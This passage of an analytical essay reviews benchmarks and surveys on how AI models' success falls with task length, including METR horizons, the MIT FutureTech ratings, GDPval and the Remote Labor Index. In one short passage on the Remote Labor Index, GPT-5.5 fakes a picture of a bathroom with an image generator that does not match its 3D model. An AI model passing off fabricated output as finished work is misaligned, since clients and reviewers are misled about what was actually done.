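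Ord hypothesizes that models fail at random, and that they fail more often on longer tasks because those tasks take more steps. The author thinks this is part of the answer, but objects that the time a task takes a human may not be proportional to the number of steps, and that a simple version of the hypothesis cannot explain why the same model has very different horizons in different domains. If accumulated random errors were the main cause, a new generation that halved the risk on every task would double all its horizons. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, success would rise from 81% to 87% on one-hour tasks and from 63% to 72% on five-hour tasks. Reliability would improve steadily at every length, and five-hour tasks would reach 80% after about two doublings.

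A second hypothesis is that errors lead to more errors. As a model works, its own earlier output makes up more and more of the text it is responding to, which is unlike most of what it saw in training. If that output contains mistakes, the model may produce the kind of work that usually follows mistakes. The risk would then rise during a task, as Zhao's results tentatively suggest. A new generation of models that made fewer early errors would also avoid the later errors these would have caused, so performance on long tasks would improve faster than a constant risk implies.

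The essay also proposes that longer tasks have vaguer goals and need more judgement. A one-minute programming task might be a ten-line function, which is easy to specify and score. An eight-hour task involves design choices, and a month-long one may require talking to future users. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an attempt to assess some of these less explicit requirements. Staff took one run at random from each software task and judged whether the project could accept the code without substantial further work. They looked for missing functions, thin tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. If judgement is the main obstacle, the next generation of models will improve quickly on long tasks that come with tests and slowly on work like the planner's bus study. The contrast between checkable and judgement tasks in METR's November results fits this prediction.

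Success may also fall because longer tasks require more specialised knowledge. Many of METR's longest tasks are cryptography or machine learning problems that require know-how that is hard to look up. The author doubts that this explains much of METR's results, because models know a great deal about those fields, but thinks it may matter more in other work. If missing knowledge were the cause, failures would cluster by subject, and a new generation of models would improve most in fields where its developer had added training material.

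The last of the five is poor management of time and resources. Getting the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment requires deciding what to try and when to stop. Models often misjudge how long their work takes or persist with a failing approach. A five-minute script requires little of this skill, so a new generation of models that acquired it would improve mainly on long tasks.

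*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative that doesn't treat a task as a chain of steps. Bradley–Terry scores, like chess ratings, give the chance that one competitor beats another. If the model's score is its horizon h and the task's score is the time t it takes a human, the model succeeds with probability h / (h + t). This is METR's logistic formula with a slope of 1. On this view, a task's length indicates its overall difficulty, and a model can fail without going wrong at any particular moment.

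Some tasks may also be beyond a model. As described earlier, GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely in METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. Independent runs would have produced about 60%. If tasks that a model always fails make up a growing share of longer tasks, the average success rate falls with length even though the model is consistent on most individual tasks. Some kinds of work would then go suddenly from nearly impossible to nearly routine with a new generation of models, while others would not change. If accumulated errors were the cause instead, users would see small improvements everywhere.

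These explanations can all be partly true. The strongest evidence is the high share of unanimous results, which counts against random errors as the main cause, because a model that failed at random would often succeed on a second attempt.

### Longer tasks with repeated runs

METR's tasks differ in many ways besides length, and few of them are office work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, built a more balanced collection of 396 tasks, grouped by how long they take a human: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 2 hours or more. Each group has 33 tasks in each of three fields: software, web research and document processing. Ten openly available models attempted every task three times with each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs.

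With the standard harness, the average success rate on a single attempt fell from 76% in the shortest group of tasks to 60% in the second and 51% in the third, and was 52% in the longest. The best models did much better. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest.

This decline is much gentler than a constant risk of failure per minute would produce. Tasks in the longest group take people at least 24 times as long as those in the shortest. If DeepSeek V3 had the same risk of failure in every minute, its success rate on the longest tasks would be 0.93 to the 24th power, or about 17%. Workers' ratings of everyday written tasks also decline gently with length.

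Khanal and colleagues conclude the opposite, that success falls faster than accumulated independent errors would predict. They base their prediction on the number of steps a model takes instead of human time, and assume that tasks in the 30-minute to 2-hour group take about four times as many steps as the shortest tasks. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. Independent errors would therefore predict 33% on the longer ones, but it succeeded on 22%. This result depends on the assumed number of steps, so it is weaker evidence than the success rates themselves.

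The drop in scores on longer tasks varies by field. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed subtasks. With this credit included, the average score in software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. It fell from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight actions from a model, such as opening a file or running a command, while a software task of the same length requires 15 to 25. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has to do. Reading a long contract takes a person an hour mainly because people read slowly, so the planner's contract analysis may be easier for a model than the time it takes a person suggests.

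Khanal and colleagues also found that runs failed before finishing the first subtask more often when tasks were longer. The share of such runs rose from 1% in the shortest group to 25% in the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. They attribute this to errors that persist from step to step. But a run that fails on its first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so the pattern fits at least as well with long tasks being harder from the start.

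These results have some limits as evidence about the best models of late 2026. The human times are mostly estimates, checked against the researchers' own times on a sample of tasks. The harness capped the number of steps and the amount of text a model could process, and long tasks were more likely to hit those caps. Scoring was mostly automatic, and for web research it accepted answers if the names matched and the figures fell within a range, so a bus study with the right numbers but a bad argument could have scored well.

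### Work that builds on earlier work

In a real project, each part depends on earlier parts. The best way to measure how much this lowers success would be to give a model the same subtask twice, once with correct earlier work and once with its own, and compare the results.

OpenHands, which makes a harness for coding agents, describes a looser comparison using EvoClaw, a test in which an agent keeps developing one program and must avoid breaking what already works. Leading agents often score above 80% on isolated programming tasks, but the best score on EvoClaw was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenHands' own harness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fully resolved the largest share of tasks, at 13%. More attempts did not let the agents finish, because progress eventually stalled. The isolated tasks may have been easier in other ways, so earlier mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap.

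Agents have similar difficulty with office work. *DeliverBench* (2026) tests them on 11 projects, with 150 subtasks in total, in areas such as financial due diligence, contract drafting and drug safety. Its researchers reconstructed the projects from real materials with 13 experts. During each project, the agent receives new materials and client feedback, and later subtasks build on documents it has already produced. The best of seven combinations of model and harness scored 65 out of 100 on the finished projects and reached the 90-point pass mark on half of the subtasks.

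Projects in this test average about 14 subtasks. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of passing each, it would pass all 14 in only about one project in 16,000. In practice it would do so more often, because an agent that does well on one part of a project is likely to do well on others. Even so, an agent that passes half the subtasks is unlikely to deliver a whole project without corrections. The pass rate doesn't show how many failures come from earlier errors, since some subtasks may be hard even when the earlier work is good.

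### Remedies

If accumulated errors are the main problem, checking the work along the way should help. Suppose the bus study has five one-hour stages and a model gets each right 81% of the time. It then completes the whole study correctly 35% of the time. If a check catches half the faulty stages and the model redoes each of those once, with the same 81% chance of success, the completion rate rises to 55%. If the check catches every faulty stage, the rate rises to 83%. The planner could do some of the checking herself by reviewing the choice of towns before the model collects any figures.

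Redoing a stage brings no gain if the model always gets it wrong. A model checking its own work also has to recognise its mistakes, and METR's November results suggest this will be harder in research than in code with tests. A commenter on the essay about long tasks asked whether training ever rewards a model for noticing and correcting its own mistakes. If it doesn't, a harness that prompts the model to check its work may not be enough.

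Khanal and colleagues tested whether a simple memory aid would help on long tasks, where models may lose track of earlier work. Their second harness let a model write notes to itself and showed it those notes at every step. For all ten models, this either lowered the partial-credit score on long tasks or made no difference. In an earlier trial with fewer tasks, Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suspect that writing notes used up steps the models needed for the task. This is good evidence against adding a notepad when steps are tightly limited, but it is little evidence about models that have learned in training when notes are worth taking.

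Training on longer tasks addresses the cause that, according to the essay, underlies all five hypotheses. It could teach a model to plan, keep useful notes and abandon a failing approach. But if the computing needed rises in proportion to the time a human would take, one eight-hour task uses as much as 32 fifteen-minute tasks, and the model may learn from only one final result. Long tasks are also harder to score automatically, particularly those that need judgement. The growth in METR's horizons is consistent with developers having found ways round these problems for software, but this evidence is indirect because newer models also differ from older ones in size, harness and the amount of training on tasks of every length.

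## Workers' ratings of everyday written tasks

Most office work has no program to score it, so the natural way to judge it is to ask someone who has done the job. Mertens and colleagues did this in their MIT FutureTech survey. They published preliminary results in March 2026, based on 17,205 ratings of more than 3,000 tasks, and a fuller edition in July, based on 60,845 ratings of 6,648 tasks. The July figures replace the March ones, though most changed little.

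### How the survey worked

Mertens and colleagues took their tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 of 18,786 tasks where a language model might cut a worker's time by more than 10%. For each task, they then had GPT-5 write scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the information needed for an answer.

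The median task in the survey takes 2.75 hours. A tenth of the tasks take half an hour or less, and another tenth take 25 hours or more. In a five-minute scenario, a restaurant's payment system has failed, and a waiter has to write out three bills by hand for a party of five, with a happy-hour discount and two rates of tax. A four-hour scenario calls for a presentation of 10 to 12 slides on a software project that is running three weeks late. In a one-week scenario, a training specialist has to design a nine-month programme for future supervisors at a manufacturing firm.

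For each scenario, five of 41 models each wrote an answer of no more than 700 words. The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025. People in the United States with experience in the occupation then rated the five answers without being told that AI had written them.

On the 1-to-9 scale described earlier, a score of 4 means an answer needs major edits, and a 6 means it needs minor ones. The scores for answers that need no edits set three standards: minimally sufficient (7 or more), average quality (8 or more) and superior quality (9). In the restaurant scenario, two bills split a plate of calamari, which is reduced from $12 to $6 for happy hour. One model charged $6 on each bill instead of $3. The mistake is small, but the waiter would have to correct it before handing over the bills.

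### Success at fifteen minutes, one hour and five hours

Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 50% were at least average and 27% were superior. At most 10% scored below 4, so most of the answers that fell short of minimally sufficient were still usable drafts.

To see how success depends on length, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, as METR does. For the minimally sufficient standard, the equation is

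log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The unit of t must be minutes. At the median length of 165 minutes the equation then gives 60%, which matches the overall average, but with t in hours it would give 71%. For a one-hour task, log₁₀(60) is 1.78, so the right-hand side is 0.54. That means odds of about 1.7 to 1, or a 63% chance of success. The table gives the results for all three standards.

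| Standard | Right-hand side of the equation | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better | 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(t) | 67% | 63% | 59% |
| Average quality or better | 0.57 − 0.26 × log₁₀(t) | 57% | 53% | 48% |
| Superior quality | −0.52 − 0.21 × log₁₀(t) | 32% | 29% | 26% |

The March equation for the lowest standard, 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(t), gives almost the same rates: 67%, 63% and 58%.

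Task length matters surprisingly little in these results. Models succeed at one-hour tasks nearly as often as at fifteen-minute tasks, but they do neither reliably. The equation gives a failure rate of 31% for six-minute tasks, which are about the shortest in the survey, and 41% for five-hour tasks, so most failures must have causes other than length.

A time horizon is a poor summary of such a flat curve. The pooled curve would cross 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at less than three seconds. Both figures depend on tiny differences in success rates, and the second lies far outside the data.

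### Newer models and larger models

These pooled results include weak and old models. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve to the leading models of each quarter, adding a term for release date:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(t) + 0.411 × r

Here r is the number of years from the start of 2023 to the model's release. The table applies this equation to two dates.

| Release date | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 5 hours |
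|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 65% | 61% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 76% | 72% | 68% |

Success rates rose by about 11 percentage points at every task length. The March edition reported a slightly larger gain on tasks of three to four hours, from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The July equation gives about 57% and 69% for the same tasks.

The leading group for the third quarter of 2025 has ten models, including small ones such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the best single model may have done better than the group's result in the table. As a group, the leading models never reached 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes, so by this standard even the fifteen-minute summary was not yet dependable in 2025. GPT-5, one of the ten, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks.

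Newer models beat older ones by similar amounts at every task length, while larger models have their greatest advantage on short tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training, beat smaller ones by about 9 points on fifteen-minute tasks and 7 points on five-hour tasks. Models from 2025 beat earlier ones by about 8 points on fifteen-minute tasks and 9 points on five-hour tasks. Both patterns remain when the analysis accounts for size and date together. They differ by more than chance would explain, but only by a few points over this range of task lengths.

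Mertens and colleagues suggest that performance on long tasks is harder to improve because a model may need extra training in how to combine the parts. A larger model hasn't necessarily had more of that training than a smaller one of the same date, but a newer model probably has. This is consistent with the idea that models do worse on long tasks because they have had little practice at them. The survey doesn't test that idea directly, because newer models also differ in many other ways.

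### Rising tides and crashing waves

The study's title refers to two ways that automation could arrive. In a "crashing wave", success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, and new generations of models quickly go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at tasks near a certain length. In a "rising tide", success rates differ little between short and long tasks, and each new generation raises them modestly at all lengths.

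METR's curve is steeper. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data from Kwa and colleagues, they got a coefficient of −1.08 on log₁₀(t), four times the −0.27 from their own data. Suppose a new model can do tasks ten times as long as its predecessor could at the same success rate. On a task where the predecessor succeeded half the time, the new model would succeed 75% of the time on the steeper curve, but only 57% of the time on the flatter one.

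For the same reason, doubling times mean different things in the two studies. In the equation for leading models, a year of progress adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success, and a tenfold increase in task length subtracts 0.308. A year of progress therefore offsets about 4.4 doublings in task length, so the doubling time is 2.7 months. This is slightly faster than METR's trend since 2024, but each doubling raises the success rate on a given task by only about two points. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the failure rate, which halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Their projection of 88% to 97% success by 2030 assumes this pace continues.

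They also show how the slope could arise from chains of dependent steps. Suppose a task of length t has N critical steps, where N is proportional to t^γ, and a model can take B such steps before its first fatal mistake, so it succeeds if B is at least N. If B varies randomly between attempts and σ measures the spread of its logarithm, the coefficient on log₁₀(t) is −γ/σ. A flat curve could therefore mean that γ is small, so longer tasks have few extra dependent steps, or that σ is large, so success depends mainly on things other than length. If σ were the same in both studies, and the number of critical steps in METR's tasks were proportional to their length, an office task ten times as long would have only about 1.8 times as many critical steps. This is plausible for a task like the training programme, because a person can draft its budget, curriculum and selection criteria more or less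 separately.

Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why their curve is flatter than METR's. Unlike METR's data, the survey has no tasks that take only seconds, but removing METR's shortest tasks changed its coefficient only from −1.08 to −0.99. Pooling many models could also flatten the curve, but most individual models' curves were no steeper than the pooled one. The researchers think the difference is more likely due to the kind of task, since METR's tasks are relatively deterministic technical problems, while the survey's are open-ended and come from many occupations. METR does not appear to have published a reply.

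Matthias Mertens describes the result with an image of people on a beach, saying in Murray's *How will AI automation hit* that "we see the water rising around everyone, step by step." He and his colleagues conclude that workers and governments will probably have several years to adapt. A smooth average is weak evidence for this, however, because it can hide sudden changes in individual tasks. If a new model went from always failing to always succeeding on a tenth of tasks, spread evenly over all lengths, the curve would rise by only ten percentage points, but the workers who do those tasks would see an abrupt change. The survey is good evidence that such changes are not concentrated at one length, but it cannot show how suddenly any one task becomes feasible.

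### Differences between occupations

Average success varies more between occupations than between fifteen-minute and five-hour tasks. The table gives results for some of O*NET's 22 groups of occupations. The coefficient is the change in log-odds of success for a tenfold increase in task length.

| Occupations | At least minimally sufficient | Average task length | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69% | 5 h | 0.06 |
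| Office and administrative support | 64% | 3 h | −0.14 |
| Management | 56% | 17 h | −0.28 |
| Business and financial operations | 56% | 14 h | −0.18 |
| Computer and mathematical | 56% | 20 h | −0.29 |
| Life, physical and social science | 55% | 16 h | −0.24 |
| Legal | 50% | 10 h | 0.07 |

The high rate for repair work covers only the written part of the job. Legal work has the lowest rate of any group, which is a bad sign for the planner's contract analysis. Her bus study resembles the social science tasks, which also fall below the average. In 11 of the 22 groups, including legal work and repair, length had no statistically detectable effect. Some of these groups are small, with only 600 ratings for legal work, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. Such estimates can also be unstable, as when the coefficient for personal care shrank from −0.93 in March to −0.39 in July.

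Occupations with long tasks tend to have lower success rates, and this accounts for part of the pooled decline. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupation, the coefficient shrank to −0.17. With that coefficient, a tenfold increase in length lowers the success rate by only about four percentage points.

### How well the results would hold in an office

The choice of tasks probably favoured the models. GPT-4 screened out work for which models seemed unsuitable. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios, checked that a model could answer them in text, and was one of the models that answered. Participants chose which of their occupation's tasks to assess and could reject a scenario as unrealistic. The option to reject scenarios protects against absurd ones, but not against ones tidier than real work. The success rates therefore apply to written tasks that already looked suitable for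 a language model.

Participants estimated the length of each task, and nobody timed it. Errors in these estimates make the curve look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues simulated this effect by starting with METR's coefficient of −1.08 and adding random errors to the times participants reported. They found that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to produce a coefficient of −0.27, and they consider errors that large implausible.

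But the simulation adds errors to the reported times as if those times were correct. They already contain errors, so the true times must be less spread out, and errors smaller than the simulation's would flatten the curve just as much. A rough calculation from the survey's published percentiles suggests that a median error of a factor of about 2.4 would do so. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four, which implies a median error of a factor of about two. If participants were that accurate, the true coefficient would be about −0.54, and pooled success would fall from 73% at fifteen minutes to 66% at one hour and 57% at five hours. That decline would be twice as steep as the published one but still gentler than METR's.

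Almost every answer also got only one rating. The researchers discarded about 43% of the original data and collected replacements because of failed attention checks, implausible times and other problems. Participants who passed every attention check gave almost the same curve as those who failed one. These checks remove careless participants, but careful ones can still misjudge an answer. As in METR's tests, such errors limit how high a measured success rate can be. If one rating in five fell on the wrong side of the line between 6 and 7, regardless of the answer's quality, the true rates for the leading models of August 2025 would be about 93%, 87% and 80% instead of 76%, 72% and 68%. Ratings could also be too high, because someone who reads an answer once, without having to use it, may overlook a wrong figure. The survey also included no answers written by people, so it doesn't measure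 how often a manager would accept a colleague's work without edits.

The most serious problem for judging five-hour work is that the tasks and answers are so short. Each scenario fits into about 150 words and each answer into 700, which leaves no room for a forty-page contract or for the passenger figures that the planner has to find for her bus study. For the four-hour presentation, the models returned formatted text with room for about 60 words a slide. For the one-week training programme, participants judged an outline that would take a few minutes to read, whereas a specialist might spend part of the week talking to managers and testing the budget. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would, if anything, have hurt performance on long tasks and made the curve steeper, and they note that 84% of answers had fewer than 600 words. But the limit could also have flattened the curve,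 because a short answer to a long task leaves out much of the detail where mistakes would occur.

In a real job, somebody also has to gather the context before a model can start. Mertens told Murray that the success rates are not the share of tasks that organisations can or should automate today. Finding and combining the information may be difficult or expensive, and regulations may restrict its use.

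The models in the survey are also more than a year old. If the trend for leading models continued for another year, those released in August 2026 would produce sufficient answers to about 83% of fifteen-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 76% of five-hour tasks. This projection covers only self-contained tasks that models answer from a single prompt. Agents that can open files, look things up and revise their drafts might do better, but they would also face longer, messier tasks that the survey leaves out.

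## Finished work compared with a professional's: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

People in the MIT FutureTech survey rated short answers without human work to compare them with. Two tests from autumn 2025 ask a model for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an animation, and have people compare it with what a professional made from the same instructions. OpenAI created GDPval, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, created the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a February review for the research group Epoch AI, reported that the best model matched or beat the professional on 74% of GDPval's tasks, but on only 4% of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

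### GDPval's tasks and judges

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built GDPval by starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within these sectors, they chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all, from editors to compliance officers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task that Brand and Burnham describe, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The manager gets a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and delivers an Excel file.

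The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, five for each occupation. The median task takes a professional five hours, the same as the planner's bus study, and the middle half take about 2.4 to 10 hours. The average is less certain because the paper gives 9.5 hours in its summary statistics and 6.7 hours in its analysis of time saved. The professionals who wrote the tasks reported these times, and others in the same occupation checked them.

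For each comparison, an expert in the occupation read the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. This took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model because, for example, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

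### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 Pro

| Model | Reported | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2025 | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | October 2025 | 29.1% |
| o3 | October 2025 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | 47.6% wins and ties |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 71% (50% wins, 21% ties) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 | 74% (60% wins, 14% ties) |

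It isn't clear whether the first four figures include ties, so a change in how ties were counted could explain part of the jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Even so, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons outright, a higher share than any model in the original paper won or tied.

We can learn little about the newest models from these scores. OpenAI did not include GDPval in the results it published with its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models independently, ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks. The model took 24 turns per task, where a turn is one round of acting and seeing the result, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. But according to Brand and Burnham, Artificial Analysis's version uses another model as the judge and only ranks models against each other, so it can't show how often GPT-6 Astra's work matches a professional's. Comparisons with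 human work are expensive. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate that GDPval's tasks alone cost more than $500,000 to produce, although they cover fewer than 5% of US occupations.

Some of the improvement on GDPval may come from better presentation. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting them. This removed stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and raised its win rate by five percentage points. It also cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%, which is still too high for work that goes straight to a client.

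Scores were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks assume a date that has now passed, such as a request for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025. These tasks have become easier because a model that searches the web in 2026 can find out what happened.

### Why winning half the comparisons is not reliability

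A win rate compares a model with a professional, so it depends on how good both are. If two professionals produce usable work equally often, each should win about half of the comparisons between them, whether that rate is 95% or 30%. A model that wins half its comparisons is therefore about as good as the professionals it is compared with, but its win rate doesn't measure how often its work is usable without repairs.

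The experts also often disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgement as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two experts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, and it averaged 71%. Ignoring ties, two experts would agree about that often if every comparison had a right answer and each expert independently got it wrong 18% of the time. A model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of its comparisons, so GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% would be closer to a perfect score than it looks. But some of the disagreement is probably about taste, such as how much detail a report should have, and those comparisons have no right answer.

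Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better. In about 29%, the expert judged it bad or catastrophic, and about 3% of all ratings were catastrophic. Catastrophic work is harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or advice to commit fraud.

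If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, 29% of the losing work was rated unusable, and all of the winning work was usable, then about 18% of its work was unusable. By this rough estimate, the other 82% was usable, roughly twice the share that won. The same calculation puts catastrophic work at about 2%, a rate that would be unacceptable in many jobs if nobody checked the work.

The 82% figure also depends on how detailed the instructions are. In an experiment on an earlier version of the tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular figures and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

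In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examined GDPval and two other tests and found that each scores only part of what the work has to deliver. In GDPval's grant-management work, for example, the score doesn't cover approving and filing the result, which a real office would also have to do. They see this as a limit on what can be concluded from the score, not a fault in the test.

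### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead collected work that had mostly already been sold. They bought past projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added some from other sources. The collection has 240 projects, each with a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. One of the longest projects, at 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another project was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

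Three people judge each project, deciding by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as the commissioned project and whether it fulfils the brief at least as well as the professional's. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

At launch in October 2025, Manus, an agent from Butterfly Effect, had the highest automation rate of six systems, at 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1% and GPT-5 reached 1.7%. The failures were often basic. Almost 18% of the results had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. The judges found 46% to be of poor quality. In some sets of architectural images, the same house looked different from one view to the next.

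The rate rose quickly in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Model | Reported by | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

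With so few projects, chance alone could put Fable 5's result anywhere from about 12% to 21%. The test setup also changed. According to Brand and Burnham, the first models had one hour per project and little suitable software. By July 2026, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The sixfold rise since launch therefore reflects both better models and a better setup. The doubling from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is better evidence that the models themselves improved, because the three models in the July results had similar setups, though Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50.

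Judges agreed with each other 94% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 71% on GDPval. Agreement was easier on the Remote Labor Index because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as models' work becomes more complex.

A model is a poor substitute for these human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. It then passed 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the human rate, and 19% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human rate. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the picture did not match its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI models are still bad at using 3D software.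 The automated judge ranked models in nearly the right order, so it can help compare them, but it can't determine whether anyone can rely on their work.

### Why the two tests disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video, audio and other media |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Usual output | Office documents, PDFs and text | Many formats, including 3D models and video |
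| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test | Mostly real projects that freelancers had completed |
| Judges' question | Which piece of work is better? | Would a client accept this, and is it as good as the professional's? |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as human time rises and, if anything, rises slightly. Models still fail at some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recording, but complete some coding and digital art projects that take people hours. Cutting the projects to five hours would therefore probably not close the gap.

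The kind of work matters much more. The few successes at launch included projects that resemble GDPval's tasks, such as written reports and code for interactive charts. Models also succeeded at some image and audio work, such as logos and sound effects. They did badly where they had to look at or listen to a result and correct it, as in architecture and game development. The planner's bus study is mostly research, figures and writing, so GDPval is a better guide to it than the Remote Labor Index.

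File formats make this difference larger. A model can write a report as text and convert it to a PDF, but a 3D design has to work in specialist software. Brand and Burnham note that some of the programs designers normally use, including Photoshop, do not run on the Linux computers in the test. Models had to use less capable alternatives, which may have caused some of the failures.

The acceptance standard explains less of the gap in scores than the table suggests, because GDPval's wins and ties also count work that is at least as good as a professional's. The benchmarks differ in how judges apply that standard. The Remote Labor Index tells its judges to think like a client, while Brand and Burnham say little is known about whether GDPval's experts do this or respond to superficial features. The Remote Labor Index's majority voting also makes a low score slightly lower. If each of three judges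 independently accepted 30% of a model's work, the majority would accept 22%.

Brand and Burnham note that more than half of GDPval's tasks depend on web research, so models have to find some of their material. But both tests supply only the files each task or project needs, so neither measures whether a model can pick out the right documents from many irrelevant ones, as tests with scattered office files do. GDPval's requests also tend to explain how to approach the task and format the result. A client's brief for a design project may leave much of this to the freelancer's taste, and Mazeika and colleagues found that such work could meet every listed requirement and still fall below a professional standard. This difference in detail could account for part of the gap, but nobody has tested the same projects with fuller briefs.

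### BRIDGE's twenty-minute estimate

Neither test reports an 80% time horizon, but *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, February 2026) estimated one for GDPval. It found that the best models reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 20 minutes. *BRIDGE* calculates the length of each GDPval task from how often models succeed at it, so the 20 minutes are not a professional's working time. If they were, the best models of late 2025 could dependably do the planner's one-page summary but not her one-hour contract analysis.

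BRIDGE uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Liu and colleagues applied it to models' results on METR's tasks, GDPval and three other collections of technical tasks. They modelled the chance p that a model succeeds at a task as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply success changes with ability. For METR's tasks, they could compare difficulty with known human times. They found that

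log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

fitted well, with each extra unit of difficulty multiplying human time by 2.26. They then used this relationship to convert the difficulty of every GDPval task into minutes.

At 80% success, the left-hand side of the first equation is log 4, or 1.39. GDPval's discrimination is about 1.10, so for the model to reach 80%, a task has to be 1.26 units easier than one it completes half the time, which in BRIDGE's terms means about 2.8 times shorter. METR's tasks have a discrimination of 3.92, so going from 50% to 80% success requires a task only about 1.3 times shorter. Success depends less sharply on difficulty on GDPval, which is one reason its 80% estimate is lower than the 54 minutes Liu and colleagues found for METR's tasks.

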